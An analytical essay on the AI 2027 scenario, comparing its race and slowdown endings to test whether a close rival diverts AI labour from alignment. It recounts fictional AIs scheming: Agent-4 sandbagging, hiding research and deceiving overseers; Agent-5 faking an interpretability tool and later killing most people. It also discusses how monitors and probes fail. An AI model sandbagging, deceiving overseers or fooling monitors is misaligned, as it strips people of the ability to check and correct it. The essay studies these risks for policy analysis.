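# The race and slowdown endings of AI 2027, and what they show about diverting AI research labour from alignment

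## What AI 2027 is and how it was written

*AI 2027* is a scenario, told as a dated story, of how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 as their best guess about the future. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese competitor trying to catch up. It splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using an AI researcher that may be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and by 2030 AI systems have taken control and killed almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain builds a safer system instead, and people stay in charge.

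Millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Its two endings share everything up to a single decision, so they look like a test of the common argument that an AI company with a rival close behind will use its automated researchers to make AI more powerful and neglect making it safe. How strongly the endings can support that argument depends partly on how the authors came to write them.

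### Authors and method

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which correctly anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning (where an AI system writes out its steps before answering) and sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hired him a year later. He broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, AI 2027, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts.

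Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dean, then a student at Harvard, estimated computing power and security. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that the events were still the team's best attempt at a prediction, and that the team did not choose them to entertain or prove a point.

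Filan (2026) interviewed Lifland at length about the writing in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP. Lifland produced a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined about six months later. The authors worked forwards from the present, writing the period up to mid-2025, then asking what would happen next and writing the following period, until they reached an ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they then scrapped the draft and started over "many times" until they had a version they found plausible. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems and decide what each would do next. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical research.

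The story is only partly based on the numerical forecasts published in its supplements. Lifland told Filan that the estimates of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the text. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and of how fast progress would be afterwards, came later. The authors used them to adjust the spacing of some milestones, but mainly to explain reasoning they had already used. Moving the story back a year or halving its speed would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes. The pace of events therefore reflects the authors' judgement more than a model's output.

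A scenario written by picking the most likely event at each step can be unlikely as a whole. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. An author who always picks the more likely option would never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event over 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The authors tried to avoid this problem, though Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events. They wrote what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AI systems turn against their makers and how far the government gets involved. The details are much less certain. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals that the AI systems acquire in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

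### Two endings, written in order

The authors finished the race ending first. They reached it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they considered it the more plausible ending. They then wrote the slowdown ending to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They kept the branch point and its problems, and looked for the most likely route from there to a future in which humans keep control. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes that this was harder because they were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult position.

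According to Lifland, the team tried for some time to write a good ending that would hold up even if two or three months were too short to solve the safety problem, but every version needed geopolitical assumptions that they could not make realistic. They settled for an ending in which OpenBrain gains a little time, cannot be confident that its fixes have worked, and turns out to be lucky. Lifland said another reason for having a second ending was that, with only one, readers might have thought the authors more certain of disaster than they were.

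This history limits what a comparison of the endings can show. The authors decided in advance that the second branch would end well, then searched for a path to that outcome. The slowdown's success in the story is therefore not evidence that a slowdown of that length would succeed in reality.

The stated goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy, and neither ending is advice. The authors hope the events do not happen and do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they say slowing down is a better choice than racing. AI Futures Project published its recommendations separately in July 2026, in *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, from 2030 to 2040.

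When AI 2027 was published, its authors regarded 2027 as the most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match human experts at any intellectual work. The most likely year can fall well before the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, because many later years can each have a smaller probability and together add up to more than half. Several newspapers later treated 2027 as a confident prediction, and the team set out its figures in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team has since revised its forecasts, and in August 2026 its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

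### Terms

OpenBrain divides its attention between two kinds of research. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks such as coding, planning and running experiments. Alignment research tries to give an AI system the goals its developers intend, and to check whether it has them. OpenBrain states those goals in a document called the Spec, short for model specification, which combines broad aims ("assist the user") with a long list of particular rules. Real companies have similar documents. OpenBrain can train a system on the Spec and observe how it behaves, but it cannot look inside the system to confirm that the training worked. A system that only appears to follow the Spec, because appearing to do so is useful to it, may behave identically in every test to one that does follow it. AI 2027 calls a system misaligned if it has not absorbed the Spec in the right way.

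The progress multiplier measures how much AI systems speed up AI research. It is the number of weeks human researchers alone would need to match the algorithmic progress a company makes in one week with AI help. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more performance out of the same computing power. In June 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 10, so one month yields about ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Overall progress speeds up by less, because the authors attribute only about half of normal AI progress to algorithms. They attribute the other half to growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate. The total therefore runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the normal speed, which they round to about five.

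The multiplier includes the time that experiments take to run, which is why an enormous AI workforce can produce a modest figure. The higher the multiplier, the more progress a company loses by pausing. At a multiplier of 10, a company that halts capabilities research for a month gives up ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress, compared with one month for a company without AI help.

### The story to August 2027

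In the scenario, AI agents in 2025 are unreliable but useful, and OpenBrain concentrates on systems that can help with AI research. By early 2026, its Agent-1 makes that research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI help. American export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership commits to catching up, begins to merge the country's AI research into a collective under DeepCent, and creates a site for a giant datacentre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

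In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and the company keeps the model in-house. In February, Chinese agents steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that DeepCent can run Agent-2. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage.

In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Coding no longer needs people, but the multiplier rises only to 4 because research also depends on judgement and on computing power for experiments. Agent-3 does much of its reasoning in strings of numbers instead of English, so researchers can no longer read that reasoning. They find that its behaviour fits the Spec, but a system that had learned to look good to them could behave the same way.

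By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July the company releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, to the public. By August the White House believes it is in an arms race. OpenBrain's multiplier has reached 25, compared with DeepCent's 10, and DeepCent is two months behind. Chinese diplomats raise the possibility of an arms control treaty with their American counterparts, without success.

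### The claim under test

In testable form, the claim is that a developer with a close rival assigns less of its AI labour to alignment research than it would without one, and that the difference changes the outcome. The diverted labour is work that AI systems do on capabilities but could have done on alignment.

A lopsided allocation of researchers does not establish the first half of the claim, which compares the same developer in two situations. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that in January 2027, the small group inside OpenBrain with full knowledge of Agent-2 includes 140 capabilities researchers and 10 alignment researchers. That is a month before the theft that helps DeepCent close the gap. Competition may still account for some of the imbalance, since AI 2027 places OpenBrain's other competitors three to nine months behind. But a company might also staff itself this way because capabilities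 earn money, or because its leaders think the safety problem is under control, and it would have those motives even without competitors.

The second half also requires extra alignment labour to produce something. The story gives a reason to doubt that it would, because Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at capabilities research. This is partly because OpenBrain has trained it on plenty of capabilities work and hardly any alignment work, and partly because alignment work is inherently harder to train. Pressure from a rival could explain the lack of alignment training, but not the inherent difficulty. If that difficulty is the main cause, a developer could move thousands of AI researchers to alignment and end up with much the same system.

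Writing a scenario can help test a causal claim of this kind because the author has to fill in each step. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve matters. A causal claim can fail in the same way. If the path from a close rival to neglected alignment and then to disaster had required an absurd decision or an impossible coincidence, that would have counted against the claim. In AI 2027, each participant on that path has an understandable reason for acting, which shows that the steps are compatible with one another.

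*AI 2027* does not show how often the events it describes would occur. Two endings by one team are not a sample, and the detail that makes a story convincing also makes that exact story less probable. Other users of scenarios rely less on any single one. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* combined six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures that officials can test a policy against. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends judging a strategy across several plausible futures, as a complement to forecasting. The endings of *AI 2027* cover a narrower range. Both begin in the same month with the same rival two months behind, and they differ in what the committee decides. Neither shows what OpenBrain would have done with its AI researchers if DeepCent had been two years behind, and the first half of the claim depends on that comparison.

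## Locate the decision: the committee vote of October 2027

In September 2027 OpenBrain begins using a new system, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. The copies raise the progress multiplier to 50, which means about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

Readers of *AI 2027* learn that Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Agent-4 treats the Spec as an annoying constraint and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec. The people who must decide what to do about Agent-4 have only indirect evidence of its misalignment.

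### The evidence about Agent-4

One sign is that copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, which Agent-3 finds while testing Agent-4 for OpenBrain. Noise would normally make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, and that the noise interferes with this. But some prompts also give better results than others for no reason anyone can find, so the improvement could be another unexplained quirk.

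OpenBrain also uses probes, which detect patterns of activity inside a model associated with particular topics. They indicate that Agent-4 thinks about deception and AI takeover quite a lot. Its job includes alignment research, which gives it a good reason to think about both, but the probes sometimes detect these topics while it is doing something else. Probes also give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every one of these alarms is false. The same doubt applies to the warnings from red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour.

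The alignment team has firmer evidence about its own methods. It has created misaligned models, known as model organisms, to see whether standard training would correct them. The models stayed misaligned, and the usual checks could not reliably detect the misalignment. Agent-4's good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, though these experiments do not show that it is misaligned.

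Several weak signs can add up to a strong one. Suppose a researcher starts with a 10% suspicion that Agent-4 is scheming, and thinks the noise result and the probe result are each three times as likely if it is scheming as if it isn't. If the two results are independent, the odds rise ninefold, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. If they share an innocent cause and count as only one piece of evidence, the probability rises to 25%. A colleague who started at 1% would reach only about 8%, even with two independent results.

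Two people can therefore look at the same evidence and reasonably disagree. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that people's concern about misalignment depends very heavily on what they believed beforehand. It predicts that real alarms will be ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore them.

OpenBrain is also fortunate to have this much evidence. Agent-4 had anticipated experiments like the noise one and underperformed on some unrelated tasks to hide the pattern, but it guessed wrong about which tasks the testers would use for comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming, in which case there would be no memo and perhaps no vote.

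### From the memo to the committee

The alignment researchers set out their concerns in an internal memo. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until the team has done more tests, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs the story under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article also describes Agent-4's ability to help make biological weapons, persuade people and do most white-collar jobs. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots encourage the backlash. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel,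 Russia and China join them.

Much of this anger has little to do with whether Agent-4 is misaligned. Many legislators want to stop AI, some because they worry about jobs or dangerous capabilities. White House officials worry about misalignment, but also about unemployment and how much power a single private company now holds.

The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, in which several government employees join the company's leaders in managing the project. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest. The people who will judge the evidence therefore include the executives who built and relied on Agent-4.

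### Three options

The concerned researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that there is a serious chance of AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. OpenBrain would return to Agent-3, which would halve its research multiplier but still leave it well above DeepCent's August level.

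Other researchers and executives want to continue, saying the evidence is inconclusive. Some add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside secure datacentres. The second argument is weak because Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors and runs the company's cybersecurity. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate that if OpenBrain spent 1% of its computing power on monitors that each need a tenth as much as Agent-4, the monitors could check only a tenth of Agent-4's computations.

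The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise. Agent-4 would receive more safety training and OpenBrain would monitor it more closely, while research continued at almost full speed. The compromise relies on training methods that failed to correct the model organisms. More training might remove the cause of the warning signs or only teach Agent-4 to stop producing them, and the committee would see fewer of them either way.

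Players have behaved similarly in Intelligence Rising, a game about AI development that a group of academics has run and refined since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the firms in it stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players may not act as real executives would, but the finding suggests that this part of AI 2027 does not depend on an unusual villain.

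All three options assume that the committee can still control Agent-4. MIRI's reviewer doubts this because he expects a system that capable to foresee a shutdown, escape from its datacentres and prepare a response. If he is right, the vote comes too late to matter much. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider an escape possible but less likely, since Agent-4 would lose more by being caught than it would gain by leaving.

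### The argument from China

Company leaders fear that a pause by OpenBrain alone "could hand the AI lead to China, and with it, control over the future". DeepCent is two months behind, and at the current speed of research it could catch up during a short pause. They argue that whoever leads in AI will soon lead in military power. By August, American defence officials were asking whether a six-month lead in AI would be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless. The leaders conclude that America must keep its lead, and that it can do so only if OpenBrain does not pause.

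Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that leaders of real AI companies have described the same dilemma, in which they fall behind if they slow down and lose control if they do not.

The committee hears of two ways America could slow down and still keep its lead, and both seem extreme and unlikely to work. The first is sabotage. DeepCent has disconnected its main site from outside networks, and earlier American cyberattacks achieved little. Serious sabotage would probably require physical strikes on Chinese datacentres. The Pentagon has been asked to plan for these, but they would risk a war.

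The second is a treaty. Diplomats considered one in August and found some grounds for hope, since large datacentres are hard to hide and nuclear arms control offers a model. But the US and China would have needed new ways to check on each other, and American officials preferred to extend their own lead. By October China had publicly joined calls for a pause. This may have been self-serving, since China was in second place, but it was a reason to test the offer before dismissing it.

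*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) disputes the real-world version of this argument, that America must race because it could not be sure China was slowing down too. *AI 2040*, by the team behind *AI 2027*, addresses the same worry by having the two governments verify their agreement, as Rodriguez and Cox describe.

The case for continuing also leaves out a third way to protect the lead. In August the White House had drawn up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to transfer other American companies' datacentres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with about 10% for DeepCent. The plan would be legally and politically difficult, but it would not require attacking China or getting its agreement. So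 even within the story, slowing down would not necessarily mean losing the lead if sabotage and diplomacy failed.

### How the votes compare

The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two votes out of ten. AI 2027 does not say which members vote differently, or whether they are executives or officials.

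Both outcomes differ somewhat from what their supporters asked for. If the committee votes to continue, it adopts the chief executive's compromise, which includes a few quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. If it votes to slow down, Agent-4 is restricted while the alignment team investigates, rather than shut off immediately as the researchers had wanted.

Competition from DeepCent is the strongest argument for continuing. A company with no rival could respond to inconclusive evidence by waiting and running more tests, and would lose little by doing so. But DeepCent is equally close in both endings, so rivalry cannot explain why the committee continues in one and slows down in the other.

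Rivalry may still matter a great deal. Without DeepCent, all ten members might have voted to stop, which would have prevented the race ending. DeepCent is a rival in both endings, so comparing them can't test this possibility.

AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), puts two American companies only one month behind OpenBrain. A second key difference from AI 2027 concerns OpenBrain's discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned, so comparing the two scenarios would not isolate the effect of closer competition either.

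AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to "immense public pressure" and to the members' own fears of misalignment. But the leak, the backlash and the evidence all come before the branch point, so they are the same in both endings. The endings differ in how much weight two members give them. AI 2027 supplies a reason for voting to slow down, but no earlier event that explains why those two members find it persuasive in only one ending.

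MIRI's reviewer finds the race ending much more believable than the slowdown. He doubts that political leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in the slowdown ending, because they are used to managing people and would tend to ask for better oversight of the same system. He does not hold this view firmly, and says leaders with an engineering background might see the problem differently.

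### A decision rule

A simple calculation shows how members could agree about the rivalry and still vote differently. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers come from *AI 2027*. Let *p* be the chance of AI takeover if OpenBrain continues, *s* the chance if it slows down, and *q* the added chance of losing the lead by slowing down. Let *T* be the loss from a takeover and *C* the loss from a Chinese lead. Slowing down is better when

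(*p* − *s*) × *T* > *q* × *C*

The left side is what slowing down gains by reducing the risk of takeover. The right side is what it costs by making a Chinese lead more likely. Dividing both sides by *q* × *T* gives a threshold:

*C* / *T* < (*p* − *s*) / *q*

Suppose slowing down cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 20% but adds 40 percentage points to the chance of losing the lead to China. Slowing down is then better if a Chinese lead would be less than 0.75 times as bad as a takeover (0.30 / 0.40). Someone who thinks a takeover would kill almost everyone, and that most people would survive under Chinese dominance, would probably slow down. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would continue.

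The threshold changes considerably with the estimates.

| Assumption | Takeover risk if OpenBrain continues | Takeover risk if it slows down | Added chance of losing the lead | Threshold for *C* / *T* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting example | 50% | 20% | 40% | 0.75 |
| The warning signs are weaker evidence | 25% | 10% | 40% | 0.375 |
| The compromise removes some of the risk | 30% | 20% | 40% | 0.25 |
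| The government can protect the lead | 50% | 20% | 20% | 1.5 |

The third row shows why the compromise is so attractive. If members believe that more training and monitoring would reduce the risk of continuing from 50% to 30%, they have much less reason to vote for a slowdown. This belief could change their votes without any new information about China. But they may believe it because the alarms have stopped, even though the risk is still 50%.

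In the last row, the government has halved the added chance of losing the lead, for example by giving OpenBrain more datacentres. Slowing down is then the better choice even if a Chinese lead would be as bad as a takeover. Rivalry therefore affects the decision through *q* and *C*, but a member's estimate of *p* can matter just as much.

Small disagreements about risk can also change a vote. With the numbers in the first row, a member who thinks a Chinese lead would be 0.7 times as bad as a takeover votes to slow down. If that member puts the risk of continuing at 45% instead of 50%, the threshold falls to 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, and the member votes to continue. Two such members would be enough to decide which ending occurs.

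The rule leaves out the value of learning more. During a slowdown, OpenBrain can investigate Agent-4 and start using it again if it turns out to be safe. If OpenBrain continues, Agent-4 may build a successor that nobody can stop. This favours slowing down when the evidence is uncertain, as long as OpenBrain can get an answer from the investigation before it loses its lead.

### If the rival's AI is misaligned too

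The committee has reason to doubt that a Chinese lead would leave people in China in control of the most powerful AI, as the calculation has so far assumed. DeepCent built its work on the stolen Agent-2, and its spies obtained the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. If OpenBrain's approach produces misaligned systems, DeepCent's may too. DeepCent's AI is misaligned in the race ending, and in the slowdown ending its developers suspect by January 2028 that it is.

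Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that DeepCent's AI would take over if it got ahead. How this should affect the committee's vote depends on whether an American lead would prevent that takeover.

If OpenBrain could use its lead to stop DeepCent's AI, slowing down alone would no longer reduce the overall risk of takeover. OpenBrain's own AI would still have a 20% chance of taking over, and losing the lead would add 40% × 80% = 32 percentage points. The total is 52%, slightly more than the 50% risk from continuing. Slowing down would also leave some chance of Chinese control.

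If an American lead would not stop DeepCent's AI, the 80% risk that it takes over remains whatever the committee decides. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one AI takes over is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 90% if OpenBrain continues, and 1 − (0.2 × 0.8) = 84% if it slows down. Slowing down then reduces the risk by 6 percentage points instead of 30. Its downside shrinks in the same proportion, because a Chinese lead means Chinese control only in the 20% of cases where DeepCent's AI does not take over. The decision therefore matters less, but the threshold stays at 0.75.

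The race ending is closer to this second case. OpenBrain keeps its lead, but its AI does not eliminate the Chinese one. The two misaligned systems eventually make a deal at humanity's expense.

A misaligned rival therefore strengthens the case for slowing down together, but not for slowing down alone. If both countries could reduce the risk from their own AI to 20%, the chance that at least one AI would take over would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%, compared with 90% if OpenBrain continued and DeepCent did nothing. China would have the same reason to agree, since a lead is worth little to a government that cannot control its own AI. Each side would still have to believe that the other was keeping its word. In the slowdown ending, the two governments discuss an agreement in December 2027 but abandon it, largely because neither believes that inspections could guarantee the other's honesty.

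## Count the research labour in each ending

When the committee votes, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and about ten people with at least a year's experience working out how to align superhuman AI. Those ten stay outnumbered in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain hires many more, replaces the AI system doing the research, and moves computing power to alignment. Counting the workers helps show which of these changes addressed a real shortage.

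### The workforce before the vote

In January 2027, the group with full knowledge of Agent-2 includes 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this group the silo.

| Work | Staff | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capabilities research | 140 | 70% |
| Security, monitoring and control | 25 | 12.5% |
| Preparedness (assessing dangerous abilities) | 15 | 7.5% |
| Alignment research | 10 | 5% |
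| Executives | 10 | 5% |

On a generous count, 50 of the 200 work on some kind of safety. But most of those 50 guard the model, watch what it does or test how dangerous it could be. Only ten work on giving it the right goals, and there are 14 capabilities researchers for each of those ten.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of ten includes only people who have spent at least a year on the alignment of superhuman AI. OpenBrain has a few more outside the silo. Many others inside the silo have trained and tested weaker systems for years but have only recently started to think about superhuman ones. OpenBrain is not unusually negligent by Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 estimate, which was that each leading AI company had between zero and a few dozen people working on this problem.

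OpenBrain also spends about $4 billion a year on the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers from outside the company, who record themselves solving long tasks so that Agent-2 can learn from the recordings. These workers are not researchers, but their work makes the model more capable, and there are 2,000 of them for every alignment researcher in the silo.

Competition explains part of this. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain concentrates on automating AI research from late 2025 because it wants to win its races against China and its American competitors. It then loses some of the people most worried about alignment because of security measures against China. In May 2027, its Pentagon contract requires security clearances for everyone working on its models. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their roles or their jobs over fears that they might become whistleblowers.

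By June OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. The other 69% goes to other work, including almost continuous further training. Human researchers spend most of their time trying to keep up with the results. Research would still slow by half without them, because they give useful direction and help with a few tasks that the copies do badly.

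*AI 2027* does not give the number of the 250,000 copies that work on capabilities or the number that work on alignment. Some certainly work on alignment. OpenBrain plans to align Agent-3, check that this has worked, and then use Agent-3 to develop ways of aligning the next model. By April it is using Agent-3 this way, although the check was inconclusive.

The Agent-3 copies make some attempt to align Agent-4 with the Spec. They fail partly because neither they nor OpenBrain's staff can tell a successful method from an unsuccessful one, and partly because decision-makers are unwilling to give up performance for safety. OpenBrain has also implicitly trained Agent-3 to agree with the company's optimistic view, which dismisses predictions of disaster. A close rival could explain why managers refuse to give up performance, but not why nobody can recognise a good alignment method.

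### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 60 times human speed. This is equivalent to

300,000 × 60 = 18 million

researchers working at human speed. In a month they do 18 million ÷ 12 = 1.5 million researcher-years of work. Ten human alignment researchers do less than one researcher-year between them.

These figures measure thinking time, which rises much more than progress does. In September, the equivalent of 15 million researchers raised the progress multiplier only to 50, because experiments had to wait for chips.

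If experiments limit the pace of capabilities research, some of the copies doing it could probably move to alignment without slowing it much, as long as their new work does not also need many experiments. Just 1% of Agent-4's copies would be equivalent to 180,000 researchers working at human speed. Moving that many to alignment would do little to help a rival two months behind.

Agent-4 already does a great deal of alignment research, because it has to work out how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. It starts out understanding little more than its makers do about how goals form inside an AI system, and it has the same few makeshift methods for changing them.

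Agent-4 concentrates on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. *AI 2027* gives two reasons why the field suits it. People find the work hard to follow, so they are easier to deceive. The work also needs a lot of thought and comparatively little computing power, so it benefits more than most research from a huge supply of AI researchers.

The same discoveries could have helped OpenBrain align Agent-5 with the Spec. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the two problems are so similar that Agent-4 can do most of its research openly. When people ask about the research, Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations and pretends all of it is too complicated for them, although only some of it is. A clear explanation might let them use the results to align Agent-4 itself.

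Counting the copies assigned to alignment would therefore falsely reassure OpenBrain. The count would include research meant to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. It would also miss most of the sandbagging, because Agent-4 does most alignment research properly and holds back only on the small part that it expects would solve the problem or expose its scheming.

By November Agent-4 understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself as Agent-5, and OpenBrain deploys 400,000 copies inside the company. The alignment team writes more urgent memos, which managers ignore. Agent-5 costs less to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less capable monitor. They leave most of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is far too weak to monitor Agent-5 effectively. Agent-5 also builds a fake interpretability tool that is accurate in every test case but wrongly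 reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

Over the next few months Agent-5 wins the trust of the committee, senior officials and eventually the public. In 2028 it persuades the American military that it needs new weapons to match China's, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two systems design a peace agreement in 2029. Both countries replace their AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

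AIs in OpenBrain's datacentres had done plenty of alignment research by then. Agent-4 took about a month to learn how to give a successor the goals it wanted, and nobody outside the Agent-4 collective could use what it learned.

### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies share. The copies then have to message each other in English, which makes it harder for them to coordinate. Weaker AI systems help the alignment team find lies in the messages, and the team uses those lies to train a lie detector.

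*AI 2027* has half a million copies of Agent-4 in the slowdown ending, but 300,000 in the race ending in the same month. OpenBrain has no reason to add 200,000 copies because of the vote to slow down, so the difference is most likely an inconsistency between two separately written endings. Half a million copies running at 60 times human speed would be equivalent to 30 million researchers, so the imbalance between AI and human labour would be even greater than in the race ending.

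OpenBrain then vets several dozen leading outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project. This raises its number of experts from about ten to about fifty. The newcomers also reduce groupthink.

The team first finds out what Agent-4 already knows. It takes saved copies of the model from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them, and asks each one the same questions about its research. Every copy claims its methods are too complicated to explain, but the questioners are interpretability experts and keep asking for details. The copies cannot agree on a story, so they contradict each other.

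Using the lie detector, the team concludes that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability and has been hiding its discoveries, which are difficult but not entirely beyond human understanding. OpenBrain's leaders finally shut Agent-4 down and bring back older models such as Agent-3. The slowdown's first major advance in alignment therefore comes from research that Agent-4 had already done, and uncovering it took only about forty extra people and some careful questioning.

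The enlarged team can explore dozens of approaches at once. It puts the most resources into faithful chain of thought, which means making a system write out its real reasoning in English. OpenBrain avoids rewarding the reasoning for looking good, because that would teach the system to disguise its reasoning. The team builds Safer-1 on this principle and adds software that rewords Safer-1's text, so that it cannot easily hide messages in its choice of words. On large tasks, separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

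Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trains it in much the same way as Agent-4. But people can usually see what it is thinking, so they would notice any serious plotting. Safer-1 has a progress multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by that time, so OpenBrain gives up more than four years of ordinary algorithmic progress each month. It loses this progress because it uses a slower system, and would lose it even if every researcher stayed in the same job.

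In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 helps to train Safer-1. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, research is moving too fast for people to keep up without help, and OpenBrain thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. The main story describes Agent-4's shutdown before introducing Safer-1, so the order of events is unclear, but Agent-4 may have done this work before the shutdown. Either way, the slowdown depends on labour from a system that OpenBrain has good reason to distrust, so the two endings are not a clean comparison between using Agent-4 and doing without it.

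Hundreds more alignment researchers have joined by January 2028. They use Safer-1 to try many training methods, read the resulting models' reasoning, and compare it with the Spec. Most of these models are misaligned, but the team can see how and try again. The team eventually produces Safer-2, which is aligned, has readable reasoning, and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Whether people could do this so quickly is disputed, and MIRI's reviewer thinks the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

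In the slowdown ending, Safer-2 works on Safer-3, which designs the superintelligent Safer-4. By April 2028, OpenBrain has far more AI labour than Agent-4 supplied at the start of the race ending.

| System and date | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Equivalent researchers at human speed | Human alignment researchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | 6 million | About 10 |
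| Agent-4, September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million | About 10 |
| Agent-4 in the race ending, October 2027 | 300,000 | 60 | 18 million | About 10 |
| Safer-3 in the slowdown ending, February 2028 | 400,000 | 75 | 30 million | Hundreds |
| Safer-4 in the slowdown ending, April 2028 | Almost 1 million | 40 | Almost 40 million | Hundreds |

The fourth column is copies multiplied by speed, and ignores differences in ability. It overstates Agent-3's labour, since its 200,000 copies do the work of only 50,000 top human coders sped up 30 times.

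The growth in AI labour cancels out much of the benefit of hiring. At the start of the race ending there are 1.8 million AI researchers, measured at human speed, for each human alignment researcher. If OpenBrain has 400 alignment researchers by April 2028, there are still about 100,000 AI researchers for each one. By then AI systems write most of the safety tests and most of the case for trusting Safer-4. Some human researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

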